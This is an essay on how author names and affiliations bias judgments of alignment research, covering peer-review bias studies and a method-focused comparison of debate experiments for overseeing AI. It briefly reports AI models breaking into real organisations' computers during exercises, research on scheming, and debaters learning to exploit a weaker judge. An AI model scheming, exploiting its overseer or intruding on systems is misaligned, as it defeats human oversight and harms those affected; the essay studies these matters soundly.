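Conferences in theoretical computer science have traditionally shown reviewers who wrote each paper. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) collects the reasons people give for this. A hard proof may take too long to check in full, so it helps to know whether the author's earlier proofs held up. An odd idea deserves more patience if it comes from someone whose odd ideas have worked before. Reviewers can also look harder at papers by people who have published bad science, and check whether two similar papers come from the same group.

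These reasons apply to alignment too, but a good track record doesn't guarantee that a result is correct. The first version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate was wrong, even though Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, was a co-author.

Names can also point to knowledge that nobody has written down. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts for the nonprofit FAR.AI partly because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and conversations over lunch. Someone who has trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders may know which results vanish when a setting changes, and choose experiments accordingly. Similarly, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to assess someone he already knows than a stranger.

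An employer's name can reveal a conflict of interest. OpenAI's staff review papers before publication, and a former researcher there told the publication Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. This is an anonymous account of one company, but if it is right, readers can be misled even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers test a safety method ten times and it works five times. If the company publishes all the successes but only two of the failures, readers see a method that worked in five tests out of seven. They couldn't detect the problem from those seven papers, but they could allow for it if they knew how the employer reviews papers.

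Three of McLean's interviewees also thought the safety community was too close to the leading companies. Researchers at those companies may want their employer to win the race to build AGI, and their contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life.

### Counting the name twice

A reader can use a name correctly and still go wrong by using it again. Bayes' rule shows how:

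odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a trusted author's claim a 0.7 chance of being true before looking at the evidence, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the paper's experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 7 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.875.

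But the author's name may also make the experiment look better, so that a small sample seems efficient and a strange result seems like a discovery. The reader then counts the author's reputation twice, once in the starting odds and again in the evidence. If the evidence looks twice as strong as it is, the reader uses a ratio of 6 and reaches odds of 14 to 1, a probability of 0.93.

Over 120 such claims, this reader, at 0.93 confidence, would expect about 8 to be false, while the correct figure of 0.875 implies 15. Even an experiment that provides no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would raise the reader's confidence from 0.70 to 0.82.

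The same mistake can work against an author. In the last row of this table, the reader distrusts the author and treats the evidence as half as strong as it is.

| Author | Before the evidence | Name counted once | Name counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Distrusted | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Two hypothetical readers from rival schools, one who trusts the author and one who doesn't, start 0.40 apart. Reading the same experiment narrows the gap to about 0.31 if each counts the author's name once, but widens it to 0.54 if each counts the name twice.

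An author's name can legitimately affect how much a result should count. If an author is known for reporting every failed run, a success in one of their papers is stronger evidence. The mistake is to raise both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio for the same reason.

### Experiments with author names

Several studies have measured how authors' names affect peer reviewers. None of them tested people reading alignment research.

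*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They measured a paper's quality by its scores from the reviewers who couldn't see names. For papers of equal quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review from someone who could see names by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review, a famous author raises it to 41% and a top company to 47%.

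Reviewers could say which papers they wanted, and those who saw names may have asked for papers by people whose work they already knew and liked, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. Shah notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and statistics.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single manuscript, so every reviewer judged work of the same quality. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received a manuscript that named Inoua, Smith or nobody.

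| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Both names were genuine, so the reviewers weren't reacting to false information. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on specific questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. This looks like the second use of the name in the model, because a reputation can't improve a table the reviewer can see. Huber and colleagues call it a halo effect, in which a good first impression spreads to everything else.

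The experiment used only one paper, and few alignment researchers differ in fame as much as Smith and Inoua. People who agreed to review the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were also milder, and among them his disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

Studies of machine-learning conferences have found smaller and less consistent effects. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 submissions. In the first year without names, scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and didn't change significantly for the rest. Acceptances hardly changed, probably because many of the affected papers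 were good enough to get in anyway. Reviewers also disagreed more, and their earlier agreement may have come partly from seeing the same names.

At ICLR an area chair makes the final decision, which matters most when the reviewers' scores are borderline. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared similar borderline papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that area chairs slightly disfavoured papers from high-ranking institutions. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.00, so the evidence is weak.

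A larger study, *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), points the other way. It examined 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points less often than papers with one. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors had posted a preprint under their names before the decision, and 0.2 points when they hadn't. The researchers shuffled the prestige labels at random and found that chance could explain the gap for those years. In 2026 the gap was 2.8 points, which the same test found was unlikely to be due to chance.

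Accepted papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations than other accepted papers. If area chairs had held them to a higher standard, they should have been better than the rest. The citation gap doesn't show that the decisions were fair, because prestigious authors may attract more citations for equally good work. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs may be using prestige as a prior on quality. That would be the first use of the name in the model, which can be accurate, but blind review exists to prevent it.

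As a compromise, reviewers at a 2023 theory conference wrote their reviews without seeing names, then learned who the authors were and could change what they had written. Shah analysed 451 of these reviews and found that reviewers changed the overall score in 32 of them (7.1%). The changes had no significant relationship to the rank of the authors' institutions. This is encouraging for readers who want to avoid counting a name twice, because they can also judge the method before looking at the name. However, in 17 reviews, reviewers changed how much expertise they claimed, with a weak tendency to claim more when the institution's rank agreed with their verdict.

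These results may not carry over to alignment. The effect could be stronger on a forum, where readers nearly always see the author's name, often know the person, and don't have to finish the post or defend a verdict. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models used as reviewers, distinguishes favouring people of high status from favouring people like oneself. The studies above mostly concern status, so they provide little evidence about loyalty to a school, which would be closer to favouring people like oneself.

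### Missed precedents

Readers who follow a few well-known people can miss earlier work by others. Even the name "mechanistic interpretability" reflects a division between communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest technical sense requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, and a looser one covers any study of its internals. People also use the word for a particular cultural movement or for the whole field of interpretability.

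The academics who accuse newcomers of rediscovering their methods belong to a separate community. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the newcomers' reply that their detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight into how models behave. It also reports that the academics were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic research, so each group had missed the other's work.

The reply supports the value of the newer work but doesn't address the complaint, because a researcher can discover something new about a model with a method somebody else invented. Missing a precedent does the most harm when the older method would have worked, as the simple probe did in DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders.

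Some academics have since adopted the label "mechanistic." Transformer quotes Saphra and Wiegreffe on its attractions, including advisers for students, recipients for grants, and "free pizza." A paper labeled mechanistic may therefore come from either community and use either community's methods.

### Papers that share authors

Several papers that reach the same conclusion look like weaker evidence if the same people wrote them. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* of research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and never developed a strong theory.

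In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues say that most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close-knit community that already expected very advanced AI soon. They accept that most of these authors are sincere, but think that people who are worried about AI may be inclined to over-interpret signs that it has gone rogue.

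Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model schemes, then reads three papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the papers are independent, the ratios multiply to 27 and the probability rises to 96%. If all three use the same test and would fail for the same reason, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 75%.

Shared authors are a reason to question whether papers offer independent evidence, but they don't settle it. One team could test different models in different ways, and two teams that have never met could use the same flawed prompt. Overlap is also hard to avoid in a small field where a few people have a great many co-authors, as Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study found. The same caution applies to the critics. *Lessons from a Chimp* has twelve authors who all work at the UK AI Security Institute, so their agreement doesn't amount to twelve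 separate judgements.

Researchers on scheming can fairly reply that worrying about a danger is a good reason to study it and doesn't prove them wrong. Summerfield and colleagues don't say that the danger is imaginary, and they recommend ways to make the research more rigorous. More evidence of misbehaviour has appeared since they wrote. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises, and this evidence doesn't depend on interpreting a model's answers to a staged test. But a model can break into a computer without hiding a goal of its own, so the incidents are better evidence of dangerous behaviour than of scheming.

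### Assumptions and labels that don't fit

Readers sometimes judge a paper by its authors' beliefs, even when its argument doesn't depend on them. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who helped write the InstructGPT paper, are well known for worrying that people could lose control of advanced AI. A reader who shares that worry might see the paper as progress toward preventing an AI takeover, while a reader who rejects the worry might dismiss the paper. But the experiment measured whether people preferred InstructGPT's answers, and the result would be the same even if a takeover were impossible.

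Jha and colleagues describe a habit of language that makes this confusion more likely. Researchers who worry about takeover often study the "goals" or "preferences" of current models as a proxy for what a future system might optimise. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to say when they are using a proxy, so that nobody mistakes a result about today's chatbot for one about a superintelligence. The school's assumptions help explain why someone chose a particular proxy, but they can't show that the proxy is good.

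They also recommend separate reviewer pools and conferences for different ideals of alignment. This would protect a paper from reviewers who reject its whole purpose, but it would also exclude the people most likely to notice a doubtful assumption.

Labels also go out of date when people change their minds. Christiano has changed his view of what most alignment research should aim for, and Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind has changed its view of interpretability. Nanda's team has given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, so the hopelessness of that goal is no reason to dismiss his latest work.

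Both published their reasons, but readers still need shorthand, and adding a date to it would prevent many of these mistakes. For example, "Nanda in 2023" is clearer than "Nanda's view", which may refer to a view he has abandoned.

### Work by strangers

A name can affect whether anyone reads a paper. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 38.5% of the people who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua, though the difference between those last two could easily be chance. Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers who could see names asked to review 22% fewer papers, and that their requests favoured papers from top universities and companies.

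*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer-science conferences, covering 21,535 articles. People new to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see authors' names, even after the researchers adjusted for the conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that showing names kept newcomers out.

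Alignment researchers sometimes take outsiders seriously. The three university researchers who repaired the theorem on prover-estimator debate joined the paper as co-authors. But an error in a proof is unusually easy to demonstrate, and a stranger with a new research agenda has no equally quick way to show that it deserves attention.

Eight of the 17 people McLean interviewed thought the safety community was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with academia, and two others said the community's jargon puts newcomers off. Safety researchers usually give practical reasons for keeping apart. According to Transformer, when David Krueger asked some of them why they avoid machine-learning conferences, some said they didn't know how to write papers for them, and others said they were too busy. These reasons are understandable, but some academics still never see the work.

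Academics judge by source too. Krueger wrote that some unsupported claims on LessWrong had led established researchers to conclude that its users were confident and ignorant. A researcher who dismisses the whole forum for that reason would miss its good work.

### How well does affiliation predict belief?

McLean's interviews, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, are a partial check on the assumption that where someone works tells a reader what they believe. He asked what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, and what the safety community should do. He found more disagreement than he had expected.

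| Position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could take over, roughly as the usual story has it | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| The community should campaign for a pause in AI development | 1 | 3 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because not everyone discussed every topic. McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions, so the sample probably exaggerates disagreement within the field. On the other hand, everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and a wider sample would have included people who don't.

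McLean didn't compare people's answers with their employers, so nobody can calculate from his results how well affiliation predicts belief. Knowing a person's employer helps predict their views only if it allows better guesses than always choosing the majority answer. That rule would be right 7 times out of 11 among those with a view on the first question, and 7 times out of 9 on takeover.

A researcher's affiliation can mislead readers about their views. Alex Turner had worked at CHAI, whose founder has warned for years about machines that pursue the wrong objective. Yet Turner told McLean that if an AI took over, it would be because a person had asked it to. He pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean from a short request.

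Support for the same agenda can also hide disagreement. Nanda called mechanistic interpretability "big if true". Evan Hubinger considered it close to essential because he thought no other method could rule out deception.

Hubinger also defended MIRI, which several interviewees criticised for relying too much on theory. None of the MIRI researchers McLean approached was available to respond, and theirs was the most important absence from the interviews. Hubinger argued that theory had been the best option when no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on, but that the best work was now all empirical. A reader who classed him with MIRI because of that defence would have got his current view backwards.

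The UK AI Security Institute is another example. It employed Summerfield and his co-authors while its alignment team was working out how debate might stop an AI from sabotaging research.

Four of the people McLean interviewed thought too many in the field adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Turner called this "hero worship". If they are right, affiliation may predict belief quite well in some groups, but ten colleagues who agree because they all follow one person provide little more evidence than that person alone.

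## Reading two debate experiments by their methods

Readers who want to judge a paper without relying on its authors' names can ask six questions about it:

1. What property are the researchers testing? Helping an overseer choose the right answer isn't the same as making a model honest.
2. What signal does the overseer receive? It could be a bare answer, an argument, a checked quotation or the model's activations.
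3. What do the researchers assume about the model, for example that it isn't trying to deceive them?
4. What is the baseline? A method can beat a weak alternative and still be no better than doing nothing.
5. What result would have counted against the claim?
6. Who could repeat the work?

Two studies of debate between language models have headline findings that seem to conflict. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate consistently helped both people and models answer questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that on many tasks a judge who watched a debate did little or no better than one who answered alone.

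### A story the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. They used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the arguments but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

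The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assigned the model the wrong answer half the time. In the main test, 21 people judged 47 questions.

| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

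The figure for people reading the story is an estimate from earlier research. For the language model, debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering alone and reading the story.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This result was not guaranteed, and it supports the hope behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

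However, much of the benefit may have come from the checked quotations. The language-model judge did even better when the researchers removed the arguments and left only the quotations, and it did worse with the arguments alone.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. In five others, which covered school mathematics, logic, advanced science, common misconceptions and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth used images that the judge could also see. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and all four judges were language models.

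The researchers plot accuracies in charts and describe the main comparisons in words. This table compares debate with the same judge answering alone. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Judge | Text hidden from judge | Same information as debaters, no images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
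| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues rely most on the middle two rows. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to oversee. The image questions also showed no clear difference (p = 0.11).

The six questions get similar answers for both studies:

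| Question | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Judge picks the right one of two answers | The same |
| Signal | Arguments and checked quotations | Arguments, with checked quotations on three tasks |
| Assumption about the model | It tends towards honesty but will argue for a false answer when told to | The same |
| Baseline | Judge alone; consultancy; judge with the text | The same, plus a consultant that picks its own answer |
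| Result against the claim | Judges do no better than alone, or persuasive debaters mislead them more | Judges do no better than alone |
| Who could repeat it | Anyone who can pay for the models and over 1,000 hours of human judging; the code is public | Anyone who can pay for about 5 million model calls |

### How much the hidden text explains

Each team also tried the other's condition. In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report debates on ten benchmarks in which GPT-4 judged copies of itself and nobody had a hidden text. Debate did worse than GPT-4 working alone on nine of them, though this was a demanding baseline, since it used the best score from several ways of prompting the model. They also had Claude 2 judge debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters, and again found no improvement.

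The studies therefore largely agree under matching conditions. Debate usually helps when the judge can't see the text, and helps little or not at all when the judge has the same information as the debaters. The headline findings differ mainly because Khan and colleagues built their main experiment around the condition where debate worked. They did so partly because, on many other tasks, a model told to defend the wrong answer often conceded, which makes the judge look accurate without testing debate.

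The judges' mistakes suggest why the text matters. When people in Khan's experiment chose the wrong answer after a debate, the honest debater had used evidence poorly in 67% of cases, usually by choosing bad quotations. Kenton and colleagues studied 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. A debater can show the doctor the page about liver injuries, but that won't help much if she has trouble following the statistics.

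In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY and found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, so hiding the text from the judge isn't enough by itself to make debate helpful.

### How much the baseline explains

Debate beat consultancy in both studies, but this is weaker support for debate than it seems, because a judge who believes every consultant will be right only half the time if the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is a form of consultancy. But a model in ordinary use normally gives its best answer.

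Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text-only tasks without a hidden text, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 84%.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers but rejects only 20% of its wrong ones. After a debate, the same judge is right 75% of the time, whichever side is correct. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 55% with consultancy, well below the 75% with debate. If the consultant is right 84% of the time, accuracy with consultancy rises to 79%, above that with debate, even though the judge is no better at spotting errors.

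Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to which method would make the better training signal. In this example, consultancy would reward 80% of the model's wrong answers, while debate would reward 25%. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when models chose their own answers. Judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the model was right, but much worse when it was wrong. This is the best evidence for debate in their paper, and average accuracy does not show it.

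Khan and colleagues found that judges became clearly more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, while Kenton and colleagues found only a small effect. Neither the text nor the baseline fully explains this difference. The two teams also chose their most persuasive arguments in different ways, so the cause is unclear.

### What the names suggest

Khan and his first co-authors worked at University College London, the company Speechmatics and the MATS programme. His other co-authors included Sam Bowman and colleagues from Anthropic, as well as researchers from Redwood Research. Kenton's co-authors included Rohin Shah and Jonah Brown-Cohen.

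The two teams found much the same thing, which a reader could miss by looking only at who wrote the papers. Kenton and colleagues say they remain optimistic about debate, and Google DeepMind continued to work on it, although the labs and headlines alone might suggest that people around Anthropic believe in debate and Google DeepMind doubts it. A reader who distrusts advocates might discount both papers because Bowman and Brown-Cohen had worked on debate before. But both papers report debate failing to help, even though the researchers probably hoped it would.

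### Later experiments

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about which people often hold strong prior beliefs. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged about as accurately, and models playing human-like personas reached 78.5%. Human judges had clearly outperformed models in Khan's experiment, so that advantage doesn't hold for every task. Accuracy after a debate can't show how much the judges learned from it, so these figures don't test the explanation based on hidden information.

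*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used questions about images to which two models gave different answers. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and both methods beat the individual models. The size of the benefit depended on which models were paired. The baseline is the models' own accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the judges would have done as well alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test with people. It reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose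 again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

This shows that debate can work even when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. A broader explanation that fits better is that debate helps when the debaters know something relevant that the judge doesn't, and the judge can use it. People who had never heard of mirror life lacked the facts, though nobody was hiding a document from them. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others, which found that without hidden information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

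The human result is weaker than the title suggests. Before the debate, these judges were less than 50% accurate because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Simply making them unsure would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages appear to come from 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

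Their results with language-model judges are harder to explain. When the researchers didn't assign the models any prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level and fell to 79%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). If both judges lacked roughly the same amount of knowledge, the broader explanation doesn't account for the opposite changes in their accuracy. They may differ in how well they follow an argument, which their starting accuracy doesn't measure.

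All these experiments used debate to answer questions rather than to train models. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts to train models through debate. Wells and others found in 2026 that training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The same year, Kenton and others reported that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. A reader who had classified Google DeepMind as doubtful of debate in 2024 would have had little reason to expect that result.

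### What the questions can't settle

Khan's team told Kenton and colleagues privately that in one setting it had always listed the correct answer first, a detail missing from the published paper. Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues guarded against this in their main results by judging each debate in both orders, but someone trying to reproduce a different run could be misled. Established researchers at a large lab can usually learn such details by asking, but a stranger who asks may not get a reply.

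Readers also can't tell from a paper which failed runs it omits. Khan and colleagues listed seven pilot experiments with people, giving the dates and number of judgements for each, and described the tasks where debate didn't help. That is good evidence of openness, but nobody outside the team can confirm that the list is complete.

The problem is worse when outsiders can't use the model at all. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4-Turbo in 2024, but only Anthropic had the early version of Opus 4.8 on which it tested automated alignment research. Readers can still check the reasoning in such a paper and whether its baseline was fair, but they have to trust the authors about the numbers, so it helps to know whether the team has published its failures before.
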